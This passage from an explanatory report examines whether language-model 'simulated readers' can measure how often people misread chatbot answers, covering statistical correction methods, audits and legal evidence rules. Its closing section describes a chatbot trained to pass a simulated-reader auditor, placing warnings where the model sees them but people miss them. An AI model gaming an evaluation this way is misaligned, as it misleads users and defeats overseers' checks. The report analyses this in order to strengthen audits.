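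Bean and colleagues' comparison of human participants and simulated patients doesn't test whether a model can simulate vulnerable readers. Both worked from accounts of someone else's symptoms, so the human participants had nothing to fear from the answer.

Hyper-accuracy matters less when simulating specialists, since a doctor would supply the missing kidney warning herself. But a dermatologist may have forgotten how some blood-pressure drugs affect potassium, while a model told to be a doctor draws on knowledge of every specialty. Specialists also draw conclusions that laypeople don't. A pharmacist who reads "no interactions reported" may infer that someone looked for interactions. The study of tense described earlier suggests that expertise can even increase the effect of wording.

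Investors also read the same report differently. A fund manager may read a company's failure to repeat last year's forecast as bad news, while a first-time investor sees nothing missing. A simulated investor has to represent one or the other. Communications aimed at investors, such as annual reports, also fall under different law. The directive excludes them, and its definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in the course of a profession. In an American case about land sales, by contrast, the FTC judged the seller's statements in light of the "sophistication and understanding" of the people who received them.

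### Hard to recruit, and hard to check

Simulating these groups has strong practical advantages. Getting permission to question children in schools can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the chatbot being tested. Patients with a rare disease may live hundreds of miles apart. Some tests would also be wrong to run on people. A false promise of a cure could hurt a dying woman even if the investigator corrected it an hour later, and testing it on simulated patients would avoid that harm.

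Simulations of vulnerable or specialised readers are hard to check because these groups leave the least evidence. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a master's thesis from the London School of Economics, notes that simulated participants could help with hard-to-reach populations, but that a model's answers tend to become more stereotypical when its training data on a group is sparse or biased. The thesis compared survey answers from 600 people in the United States and Egypt, on how far they approved of various policies, with 18 simulated datasets made with three models and three levels of detail in the prompts. The simulations reproduced the overall trends in approval but matched the Egyptians considerably less well than the Americans, and changing the amount of detail had little effect. This is one student project about opinions, so it deserves modest weight, but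 it suggests that a longer description in the prompt won't make up for a model's missing knowledge of a group.

The hurricane study by Wang, Guo and McCarty is more direct evidence about vulnerable people, although it also concerns survey answers rather than reading. They surveyed 946 Florida residents after Hurricane Milton in 2024 and tested how well language models could fill in missing answers, such as how stressful people had found their preparations. Of the 189 people held out for testing, 72 counted as "compound-vulnerable" because they had at least two of four characteristics: a low income, a rented home, a health problem, or a race other than white.

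The best version of the method did slightly better than the best conventional one, with a typical error of 1.44 points compared with 1.50. Its average signed error was close to zero, at −0.12, but subgroups had larger errors in opposite directions that cancelled out in the average. Every language-model setup tended to predict values that were too low for the compound-vulnerable respondents. The researchers recommend reporting errors for each subgroup. Studies of misreadings should also report errors for combinations of characteristics, since a simulation might be accurate for older readers and for poor readers but not for people who are both.

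Wang, Guo and McCarty also point out that the people worst affected by a disaster are the most likely to be missing from a survey, because they have lost their homes or their internet connection. Similarly, the sickest patients don't fill in questionnaires, and people who read poorly avoid them. A simulation can therefore match all the available data on a vulnerable group and still be wrong about its most vulnerable members.

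An investigator can trust a simulation of vulnerable or specialised readers only after recruiting some of those readers to check it against. This makes little sense for a single text, but it can be worthwhile for a company that will test hundreds of answers on the same audience, particularly if the human results can also be used to correct the simulated ones.

### Small panels and people who know the group

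The alternative is a small *purposive panel*, whose members investigators choose because they belong to the group. Investigators might recruit through adult literacy classes, dialysis clinics or schools, which avoids the careless respondents who claim rare conditions in online surveys. The interview has to suit the participants, so investigators should read the questions aloud to anyone who reads poorly and keep sessions with sick people short. Panel members can explain in their own words what they would do next instead of ticking boxes. Clinicians use this technique, called *teach-back*, to check whether a patient has understood. Investigators should give everyone the correct information before they leave.

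A panel of 20 can show that a misreading exists, but it can't measure the rate precisely. If a share *p* of the group would misread the text, and the panel members resemble a random draw from the group, then

chance that at least one of *n* people misreads it = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 15 percent of readers misread a text, the chance that at least one person in a group of 20 will misread it is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96 percent. With ten people it is 80 percent. But a group of 20 gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. If three of them misread the text, the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about 3 to 38 percent. If none do, the rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. People who attend a literacy class also differ from those who avoid one, and these calculations don't account for that difference.

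Investigators can also ask *expert informants*, people who work with the group every day. A dialysis nurse has heard patients explain why they thought a food was safe, and an adult literacy teacher knows which sentences her students get backwards. But a nurse sees only the patients who come to the clinic, and she may share some of the model's stereotypes. Asking her about particular incidents ("What did the last patient who got this wrong tell you?") is safer than asking what percentage of patients would misread a text.

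Her list can also be used to test the simulation. The investigator can run the simulated patients first, without showing the model the list, and count how many of the nurse's examples they produce. If the nurse has seen eight misreadings and the simulation produces five of them, the panel interviews should still cover all eight.

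## Can a small human sample correct a simulated panel?

A small human sample can remove the bias from a simulated panel's estimate, but the corrected estimate is often hardly more precise than one from the human sample alone. The usual method, *prediction-powered inference*, calculates the average difference between simulated and human answers on a small set of cases and subtracts it from the simulated result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed it for scientists who have a few real measurements and many machine predictions, such as predictions of protein shapes (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). For averages and percentages, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians were already using.

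### The estimator

Let *Y* equal 1 if a person holds the false belief after reading the text, and 0 if not. Let *f* be the simulated reader's answer in the same case. The investigator has only *f* for a large number of cases, *N*, and both *f* and *Y* for a small number of matched cases, *n*. Then

corrected rate = average of *f* over the *N* cases − average of (*f* − *Y*) over the *n* matched cases

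Suppose 10,000 simulated readers see the salt answer and 4 percent misread it. The investigator also shows it to 200 people and a simulated counterpart of each person. Thirty-six of the people (18 percent) and 8 of the counterparts (4 percent) misread it. The corrected rate is 4 − (4 − 18) = 18 percent.

This is the same as the human result, so the 10,000 simulated readers did not change it. They affect the estimate only if the 200 counterparts misread the answer at a different rate from the other simulated readers. If 6 percent of the counterparts had misread it, the 200 people would seem to include too many of the kind of reader who misreads it, and the corrected rate would be 4 − (6 − 18) = 16 percent. The large simulated panel therefore serves as a check on whether the human sample is unusual.

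The variance of the corrected rate is

variance = Var(*f* − *Y*) / *n* + Var(*f*) / *N*

and 1.96 times its square root gives the 95 percent margin. The second term is negligible with 10,000 simulated readers. The first depends on whether the simulation marks the right people as misled. If it marks people more or less at random, its errors add to the ordinary variation in the human answers, and the margin is wider than with no simulation at all.

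Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the simulation an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (simulated rate over the *N* cases − simulated rate over the matched cases)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The most precise result comes from

λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*f*))

which the investigator can estimate from the data. The table shows the margins for the salt example. Without a simulation, the 200 people would give 18 percent, plus or minus 5.3 points.

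| Of the 8 counterparts who misread, how many matched a person who also did | Correlation, *r* | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.44 | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 4 | 0.17 | 5.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 2 (close to chance) | 0.04 | 5.9 points | 5.3 points |

Even the first row shows only a small improvement, although every simulated reader who misread the answer was matched to a person who also misread it. The simulation missed the other 28 misled people, so its correlation with the human answers couldn't exceed 0.44. Variance compression therefore limits how much a simulation can save even after the correction removes the bias, and a simulation in which no reader misreads the text contributes nothing.

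Verbalized distributions avoid this limit because the simulated answers can be probabilities. A simulation might assign a 20 percent chance of misreading to everyone who was misled and 0.5 percent to everyone else. Its average would still be about 4 percent, but its answers would correlate perfectly with the human answers.

### How many people does the simulation save?

With the best weight, the variance is

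Var(*Y*) / *n* × (1 − *r*² / (1 + *n*/*N*))

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this variance is close to the variance from the people alone multiplied by 1 − *r*². The estimate is then about as precise as one from *n* / (1 − *r*²) people alone, a number called the *effective sample size*.

| Correlation between simulated and human answers | 200 people count as about |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 270 |
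| 0.7 | 390 |
| 0.9 | 1,050 |

The two simulations described earlier that answered "the persona, not the person" correlated with real people's answers at 0.26 and 0.28. At those correlations, adding the simulated answers to a sample of 200 people would make the estimate about as precise as one from 215 or 217 people alone.

Adding more simulated readers soon stops helping much. With a correlation of 0.3, 2,000 simulated readers raise the effective sample size from 200 to 218, and 10,000 raise it to 219. If a human reading costs $4 and a simulated one costs one cent, 2,000 simulated readings cost $20 and replace about $70 of human readings, while 10,000 cost $100 and replace less than $80. *mixedsubjects* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions.

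Social scientists have used this approach under the name *mixed-subjects design*. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose treating human participants as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. In one application, they added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that gain corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35. The same paper describes work by Krsteski and colleagues, who started with 100 human responses to each of two large surveys and gained at most 14 percent.

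Hullman and colleagues attribute these modest gains to inaccurate model predictions, statistical methods that don't yet use the data as efficiently as they could, and inconsistency in people's answers. A better model would not make people more consistent. If people's answers correlated at only 0.6 when they took the same test twice, even a perfect prediction of each person's usual answer would make a sample of 200 people as informative as one of about 500 at most.

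### How many people is a simulation worth by itself?

A company may want an estimate for a new text before anyone has read it. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a method that requires human answers only to similar, earlier questions. For each earlier question, the method calculates a confidence interval from the first *k* simulated answers and checks whether it contains the human result. When *k* is small, the interval is wide and usually contains the human result. As *k* grows, the interval narrows around the simulation's average and, if that average is wrong, starts to miss the human result. The method picks the largest *k* that keeps misses acceptably rare, and uses that many simulated answers for the new question.

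In their illustration, the true figure is 40 percent and the simulation's is 60 percent. After about 18 simulated answers, the interval no longer contains the true figure, and generating thousands more would only narrow it around the wrong one.

Once adjusted for the extra width the method gives its intervals, *k* also estimates how many human respondents the simulation is equivalent to. On 385 questions about social opinions, GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 maths questions for middle-school pupils, every model was equivalent to around 20 people or fewer. Misreading is probably more like the maths test than the opinion survey, since misreading a text and answering a maths question incorrectly both involve getting something wrong. If the true misreading rate is 18 percent, a sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage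 points, and a sample of 20 has one of about 17. Neither sample could show whether the rate is above the rough legal threshold of 10 percent.

All eight models are now old, and current ones might be more useful. The guarantee applies only on average across questions like the earlier ones, so a 95 percent interval can miss the truth for one text in 20. The missed text could easily be one that misleads people in an unusual way.

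### Matching people or matching texts

The matched cases can be people or texts, and the choice determines what the corrected figure describes. The salt example matched people, pairing each of the 200 participants with a simulated reader who had the same recorded profile and read the same answer. This gives the misreading rate for that one text, with a margin of error, but no information about other texts.

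Suppose a company has 1,000 chatbot answers and uses simulated readers to estimate how often people would misread each one. The estimates average 5 percent. The company then picks 50 of the answers at random and shows each to 20 people. On those 50, the average misreading rate is 12 percent among people and 4 percent in the simulation. The simulation is 8 points too low on the sample, so the corrected average for all 1,000 answers is 5 + 8 = 13 percent.

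From this, the company learns how often its chatbot misleads people overall, but not which answers mislead them. Adding 8 points to every simulated rate would leave the answers in the same order. An answer that misleads 40 percent of people but only 3 percent of simulated readers would still look like one of the safest.

To estimate a net misreading rate, the investigator corrects the rates for the tested text and the control text separately, then subtracts the control rate from the tested rate. Each correction needs its own human readers.

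In both designs, the matched cases must come from the same population as the rest. A company that showed people only the 50 answers it was most worried about would probably overestimate the average gap. The investigator also must not use the matched answers to build or tune the simulation. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that using the same data for tuning and correction makes the predictions look too accurate and the confidence intervals too narrow. Soós and colleagues tuned their forgetful reader on 30 students, so correcting it would require different people. An investigator with 200 participants could use 100 to improve the prompt and the other 100 to measure the remaining error.

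The method also treats the human answers as correct, so any error that AI agents or forced exposure introduced into those answers remains in the corrected rate.

### Using disagreement between models to choose what people read

A company that can afford human readers for only some of its texts might choose the texts that different models disagree about. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested a similar idea on opinion surveys. Six language models simulated people in 12 countries answering 60 questions. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than 10 points off, and tested whether the models disagreed more about the wrong estimates.

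The models' answers tended to differ more when an estimate was wrong, and this pattern was much clearer for differences between two countries than for percentages in a single country. Given one wrong and one right estimate, the answers differed more on the wrong one 87 percent of the time for differences and 71 percent of the time for single percentages, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Disagreement among the models can't reveal an error they all share. Shared errors made up 58 percent of the total error variance, and about two-thirds of that shared variance was the same in every country. If all the models overestimate an answer by 15 points in both France and Japan, the error cancels out when the two countries are compared. This helps explain why disagreement was a better guide to errors in the differences between countries than to errors in the estimates for each country.

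Zerhoudi then calculated what would happen if researchers sent the 20 percent of differences with the most disagreement to people. Of the remaining differences, 51 percent were too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, the share that were wrong fell from 63.7 to 54.8 percent. Disagreement therefore helped to decide what to check first, but most of the classifiable estimates left to the simulation were still wrong.

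A net misreading rate is also a difference, but shared errors may not cancel as fully. In the earlier illustration of variance compression, the simulated net rate was about 2.5 points instead of 13. If every model compressed the rates by about this much, they would all produce nearly the same wrong net rate.

The salt answer could well cause such an error, because every current model has learned about potassium and kidneys. Suppose six models estimate its misreading rate at between 3 and 5 percent, and another text's rate at between 5 and 35 percent. A company that followed disagreement would test the second text and publish the salt answer without testing it, although the salt answer misleads 18 percent of people. *Wrong Together* provides some evidence of this danger. When Zerhoudi looked only at the option that the models chose most often for each question, a wrong single-country percentage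 drew more disagreement than a right one only 35 percent of the time. That is worse than chance, although this way of selecting the options may have contributed to the result.

The company should therefore also test a random sample of the texts on which the models agree. Suppose it shows people 30 of the 200 texts with the most disagreement and 20 of the other 800, and the simulation underestimates misreading by 10 points in the first group and 5 in the second. The average underestimate across all 1,000 texts is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points. An unweighted average of the 50 tested texts would give 8 points, because the texts with the most disagreement are overrepresented among them.

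### Why a correction may fail on the next text

The size of the gap between human and simulated rates depends on what the text requires of its readers. A simulation that misses the effect of an omitted warning may do quite well on an exaggerated claim. Adding the 14-point gap measured for the salt answer to every simulated rate can therefore produce large errors. If a clear answer misleads 3 percent of people and 2 percent of simulated readers, the corrected estimate would be 16 percent, enough to send the company looking for a problem that isn't there. Multiplying the simulated rate by 18 / 4 instead would give 9 percent, which is still three times the true rate.

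*Wrong Together* tested whether corrections transfer. For each answer to each question, Zerhoudi measured the models' average error in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Using corrections from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6 points. In these surveys, corrections worked for new people but not for new questions. By analogy, a gap measured among American readers of the salt answer might help correct estimates for its British readers, but not estimates for an answer about mortgages.

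A more flexible method predicts the gap from features of each text, such as its length or whether it leaves out a warning. Hullman and colleagues describe this as plug-in bias correction. The method needs human results for enough texts to estimate how the gap varies, and it can't predict a kind of misreading that none of those texts caused.

A simulated panel that reproduces past studies well may still need correction. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues, in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects from 156 published studies. Depending on the model, the simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where people had shown none. A company might similarly find that simulated readers notice every misleading sentence it has tested, and only later discover that they also react to harmless ones.

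High accuracy isn't enough either if the errors are related to what the investigator is studying. The same paper describes an experiment by Egami and colleagues using artificial data. Predictions that were 90 percent accurate produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

A new model version can also invalidate a correction. In Pew's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 underestimated strong approval of Trump among his voters by 19 points, while GPT-5.1 overestimated it by 23. Adding Claude's 19-point correction to GPT-5.1's estimate would put strong approval at 107 percent. Two versions of the same model may differ less, but the company would have to measure the difference to find out.

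When only the model behind the simulated readers has changed, the company can give the new model the same matched texts and compare the model's answers with the human answers already collected. This costs almost nothing if the company has kept those human answers private.

Changing the chatbot costs more because the company has to recruit people to read the new answers. The new version may leave out different facts or phrase its warnings differently, so its answers no longer belong to the population that the company sampled, and the earlier human results apply only to the old answers.

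## Can simulated readers stand in for a significant minority in an audit?

Simulated readers can help an auditor decide what to test on people, but the evidence so far doesn't justify using their results to rule a text safe. Suppose a regulator asks an auditor to examine 10,000 of a chatbot's answers and find those that mislead at least 15 percent of readers. Showing every answer to 300 people at $4 a reading would cost $12 million, not counting control texts. Simulated readers could do some of this work in three ways, and their mistakes matter more in some than in others.

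The auditor could use simulated readers to suggest possible misreadings for the human panel's questionnaire. If they suggest a false belief that no real person holds, the questionnaire includes one unnecessary question. Missing a real misreading is worse, because the panel then gets no closed question about it, though people may still mention it in answer to the open question.

Simulated readers could also rank the answers, so that human panels test the ones with the highest simulated misreading rates first. A false alarm then wastes a $1,200 panel. A miss leaves a misleading answer far down the list, and the money may run out before a panel tests it. The same could happen if the auditor picked answers at random, so even a weak ranking is better than none, provided nobody assumes the untested answers are fine.

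Finally, the auditor could certify an answer as safe because few simulated readers misread it. Wrongly certifying an answer can do far more harm than a false alarm, which leads to an unnecessary rewrite. If 100,000 people read a certified answer that misleads 18 percent of them, 18,000 finish with a false belief, and the certificate gives the company a reason not to check again.

### How many misleading answers survive a simulated screen?

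Suppose 500 of the 10,000 answers are misleading by the auditor's standard. The *miss rate* is the share of these 500 that the simulation passes, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of the other 9,500 that it flags. The table shows the results for three invented simulations.

| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Answers flagged | Misleading answers among them | Answers passed | Misleading answers among them |
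|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1,350 | 400 | 8,650 | 100 (1.2%) |
| 60% | 10% | 1,150 | 200 | 8,850 | 300 (3.4%) |
| 95% | 1% | 120 | 25 | 9,880 | 475 (4.8%) |

The simulation in the middle row is useful for ranking answers. About 17 percent of the answers it flags are misleading, compared with 5 percent of all 10,000, so a human panel that tests flagged answers will find misleading ones about three and a half times as often as a panel that tests random ones. But the simulation is of little use for certifying answers, because 3.4 percent of those that pass the screen are still misleading.

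The last row shows what severe variance compression could do. Hardly any simulated readers misread anything, so the chatbot appears to have the best record of the three, even though 475 of the 500 misleading answers passed the audit.

The simulation can't reveal how many misleading answers it has passed. To estimate that number, the auditor can take a random sample of the passed answers and test them on people:

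misleading answers remaining = answers passed × (misleading answers found / answers checked)

If people check 300 of the 8,850 answers in the middle row and find 10 misleading ones, the estimated number of misleading answers in that row is 8,850 × 10 / 300 = 295, with a 95 percent interval from about 140 to 540. The auditor then has a rough total, but can identify only the 10 that people found.

Even if the auditor found no misleading answers in the sample, nearly 90 of the 8,850 could still be misleading. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than ten are, the auditor would have to check about 2,300 and find none misleading.

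The human checks can also be wrong, especially with small panels. Suppose that 50 people read each answer, and the auditor counts it as misleading if at least eight of them misread it. The auditor would catch about 81 percent of answers that mislead 20 percent of the population, but would also wrongly flag about 12 percent of answers that mislead 10 percent of the population.

False alarms can badly distort the estimate when misleading answers are rare. If the human check catches 80 percent of the misleading answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will flag about 7.5 percent of the passed answers, more than twice the true share. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for this:

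true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (7.5 − 5) / 75, or about 3.3 percent. Alternatively, the auditor can show the 20 or so flagged answers to larger panels of new readers, which would cost much less than using large panels for all 300 answers.

The misleading answers that were passed will probably have something in common, such as a missing medical warning. The auditor should therefore check more of the passed answers on topics where an omission could hurt someone, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

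### The case for simulated reasonable people

Arbel (2025), a law professor, argues in *The Generative Reasonable Person* that courts and regulators should use simulated people to check their own intuitions. Judges often have to decide what a reasonable person would think without evidence of what people do think. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, for example, a judge decided without a survey of the teenagers a television advertisement was aimed at that no reasonable person would take its offer of a fighter jet for Pepsi points seriously. Arbel proposes simulation as a cheaper source of evidence because surveys and mock juries cost too much for most disputes.

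He tested the idea by repeating three published studies of how ordinary people make legal judgements, using up to eight language models and nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. In the first two, he randomly assigned different versions of a story to separate sessions with a model. The sessions shared no memory, so a model's answer to one version could not affect its answer to another.

In the first study, on negligence, people judged someone who had skipped a safety precaution more harshly when 90 percent of others took it than when 10 percent did. The cost of the precaution mattered much less to them, although law textbooks emphasize it. The models' judgments also depended more on common practice than on cost.

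In the second study, a shop assistant lied to a customer who wanted only the reward points from a purchase. The lie was about either what the product was or whether it earned points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but also that he had consented more fully to the purchase when told that lie. Seven of the eight models reproduced the importance result, and seven reproduced the consent result.

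The third study was about a $2.99 fee that a company had hidden in the small print of a contract. People rated the chance that a court would enforce the fee highest, how far the customer had consented to it lower, and its fairness lowest. All eight models gave the same order.

These results are good evidence that the models do more than repeat legal doctrine, because in the first two studies the results go against doctrine. They are weaker evidence that the models could predict an unpublished result. The original studies appeared several years before the models, so a model trained on text about them could have learned the direction of each effect. Arbel acknowledges that he can't completely rule this out.

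The sizes of the effects matched less well than their directions:

| Change in the story | Change in people's ratings | Change in models' ratings | Models' change divided by people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution common instead of rare (negligence, 21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 | 1.9 |
| Precaution cheap instead of costly (negligence, 21-point scale) | 1.11 (not significant) | 4.41 | 4.0 |
| Lie about points instead of product (importance, 7-point scale) | 0.85 | 1.40 | 1.6 |
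| Lie about points instead of product (consent, 7-point scale) | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

Arbel concludes that the models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. He recommends using them as a preliminary screen, and using surveys and focus groups for important decisions. He also wants anyone who uses the models in court to disclose the model, the prompt and the descriptions of the simulated people, so that the other side can try alternatives.

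### Why the right direction doesn't give the size of a minority

Arbel says that models have a "majoritarian bent", meaning they favour common opinions over rare ones. He thinks this helps them simulate the reasonable person, but warns that it can marginalize minority perspectives. He also lists consumer deception among the areas where the method is most directly useful, because the legal question there is what ordinary people believe. But the FTC's rule also protects a significant minority, and the tendency that helps a model imitate the typical reader makes it worse at detecting when that minority is deceived.

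A simulated panel can match the average answer of a human panel and still miss a significant minority. Suppose people rate the statement "anyone can use salt substitutes safely" from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). If 85 percent answer 2 and 15 percent answer 7, the average is 2.75. A simulated panel in which 25 percent answer 2 and 75 percent answer 3 has the same average, but none of its members believes the statement.

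Matching the direction of an effect is not enough either. If a text raises a false belief from 5 to 20 percent among people and from 1 to 3 percent among simulated readers, the direction matches, but only the human result would concern a regulator. An auditor also couldn't apply one standard correction, because Arbel's models exaggerated some effects and understated another. If errors of the same size affected misreading rates, a simulated difference of 10 percentage points could mean a human difference of 2.5 points (if the model exaggerated it fourfold) or about 30 (if the model showed only a third of it).

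In Arbel's three studies, too, people judged a situation that the researchers had described. They weren't asked what a text had led them to believe. He does suggest such a test for a juice labelled "made from natural fruit" that contains artificial flavours. Half the simulated shoppers would see only the front label, and the other half would also see the ingredients. If those who saw only the front more often believed the juice was entirely natural, he argues, this would show that the label is confusing. That would be a good reason to test the label on people, but the simulation wouldn't show whether the label misleads 5 or 25 percent of them. A model also reads the ingredients every time it receives them, while many shoppers never turn the carton round to look.

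### Simulated surveys in court

In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026), who prepare surveys for lawsuits, recommend a similarly limited role for simulated respondents. They suggest that simulated respondents help decide whether to run a human survey and how to design it, "rather than serving as evidence". A lawyer could use them to find ambiguous questions, or to see whether a result is likely to depend on how the survey is structured. Simulated respondents might also replace some pilot studies, if research confirms that they are reliable.

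All three work for the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, and Giri designs and runs surveys for litigation. The firm therefore has a commercial reason to say that courts still need human surveys. But it could also make money from simulated ones, and its advice is consistent with the evidence that simulations estimate minorities poorly.

Even this limited use is open to abuse. A company accused of deception could try 50 questionnaires on simulated respondents, find the one that makes its advertisement look least deceptive, and run only that one on people. The court would see a human survey and might never learn how the company chose the questions. Each side should therefore disclose its simulated trials along with its human results.

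If a party offers a simulated survey as evidence in an American federal court, it will probably do so through an expert witness. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, says that Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI. For the salt answer, the expert would need human results for similar texts to show that the simulated readers give accurate misreading rates for such texts.

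The committee has also considered a new Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert. For example, a manager might testify that a chatbot rated the company's advertisement as clear. The proposal would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such evidence, so that a party could not avoid them by leaving out the expert. The committee published a draft on "machine-generated" evidence in August 2025. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the committee received testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

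Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether the rule was needed yet. In its report of 17 May 2026, the committee did not recommend action "at this time", but it revised the draft and planned to study it further. The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead. Except in exceptional circumstances, it would require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The other side would also have to receive notice.

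The rule won't settle the status of simulated surveys soon. It could not take effect in any form for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee first wants to consider a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and hold a symposium, according to Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026). It may also drop the idea. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive" public comment, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). That is true of the 2025 draft, but the committee's report describes the revised draft as still under study.

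### Confusion audits with a cap

A regulator could also measure confusion routinely instead of waiting for a lawsuit. Willis, Hastak and King (2018) examined this idea for Australia's financial regulator in *Customer Confusion Audits*, which a Stanford Law School research centre published in 2023. In a *confusion audit*, independent experts test a representative sample of a company's actual customers on key facts about what they bought, such as its cost and the limits on its benefits. A *confusion cap* limits the share of customers who may get these facts wrong. Exceeding the cap can be evidence that the company has broken the law.

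The company can choose how to stay below the cap. Willis and colleagues argue that this is more promising than requiring particular disclosures, which have often failed. In one experiment they cite, researchers added a slider to a credit card website to show the fee for transferring a balance. The share of people who realized there was a fee rose from about a third to nearly three-fifths. They also cite a precedent in medicine. Before a company can sell a drug widely without a prescription, the US Food and Drug Administration requires the company to show, in a trial of over-the-counter sales, that actual customers understand the directions.

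Applying this to a chatbot would require several changes. People can ask a chatbot about anything, so it has no short list of key facts like a credit card's. A regulator could start with subjects where mistakes are dangerous and have specialists write the key facts for each. For salt substitutes, the key facts would include who should avoid them.

The auditor would also need access to real users and the answers they received. Unlike bank customers, many chatbot users don't give their names, and their questions may reveal an illness. The company could show a short questionnaire in the chatbot a day after a conversation, and the auditor could choose who receives it. Many users would ignore it, and those who trusted the answer most might see no reason to reply.

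A cap on confusion also counts false beliefs that the company didn't cause. That makes sense for a bank that profits from a customer's mistake, whatever its source, but is less fair for a chatbot. If 12 percent of people already think that anyone can use salt substitutes, a chatbot that leaves this belief unchanged would exceed a 10 percent cap without having misled anyone. To address this, the auditor could randomly give some users a corrected version of the answer and cap the difference in false belief rates between the two groups.

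The regulator could also set separate caps for subjects such as medicines and loans, because an average across all answers can hide a few dangerous ones.

Simulated readers could help the company prepare for such an audit and help the auditor choose which subjects to examine. They could not replace the company's customers, because the cap concerns what those customers believe.

### Training a chatbot against its auditor

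Simulated readers become less useful to an auditor if the developer has trained the chatbot by rewarding answers that fewer of them misread. Some of the resulting changes would help people too, but others would reduce misreadings only among the simulated readers.

Suppose the salt answer misleads 20 percent of people and 4 percent of simulated readers, and the developer is considering two new versions. One opens with a warning about kidney disease and misleads 5 percent of people and 1 percent of simulated readers. The other puts the same warning at the end of a long answer, where many people never see it but the model always does. It misleads 18 percent of people and 1 percent of simulated readers. The simulated rates are the same, so the training can't use them to choose between the two versions. If the training also rewards answers that users rate highly, and users prefer answers that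 don't start with a warning, it will favour the version with the warning at the end.

The same thing can happen across a whole audit. Suppose the simulation that missed 60 percent of the 500 misleading answers flagged the other 200, and the developer rewrites each flagged answer until it passes. If half of the rewrites fix the problem for people and half only make the simulation stop flagging the answer, 400 misleading answers remain. The chatbot has improved slightly, but an auditor who runs the same simulation will find no misleading answers. The simulation's miss rate has risen from 60 to 100 percent, so any miss rate the auditor measured before the training is out of date.

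An auditor can use a different model from the one used in training and keep its identity secret. This helps only when the two models make different mistakes, and the models in Zerhoudi's opinion surveys made many of the same ones. Both models would probably also read a warning in the last line, no matter how many people missed it.

Testing a new human sample after training has finished is better protection. The auditor should choose the answers at random and recruit the readers independently of the developer. Soós and colleagues partly did this by testing their trained model's articles on new people. Wen and colleagues found that training on people's approval can make wrong answers more convincing, so the questions should measure what readers believe.

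Repeated human audits can also pass a chatbot that should fail. Suppose such a chatbot has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits 20 such versions, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The auditor should limit the number of attempts or count every attempt in the published result. After each audit, the auditor can give the developer the human results so that the developer can correct the tested answers, but the next audit has to use new answers.
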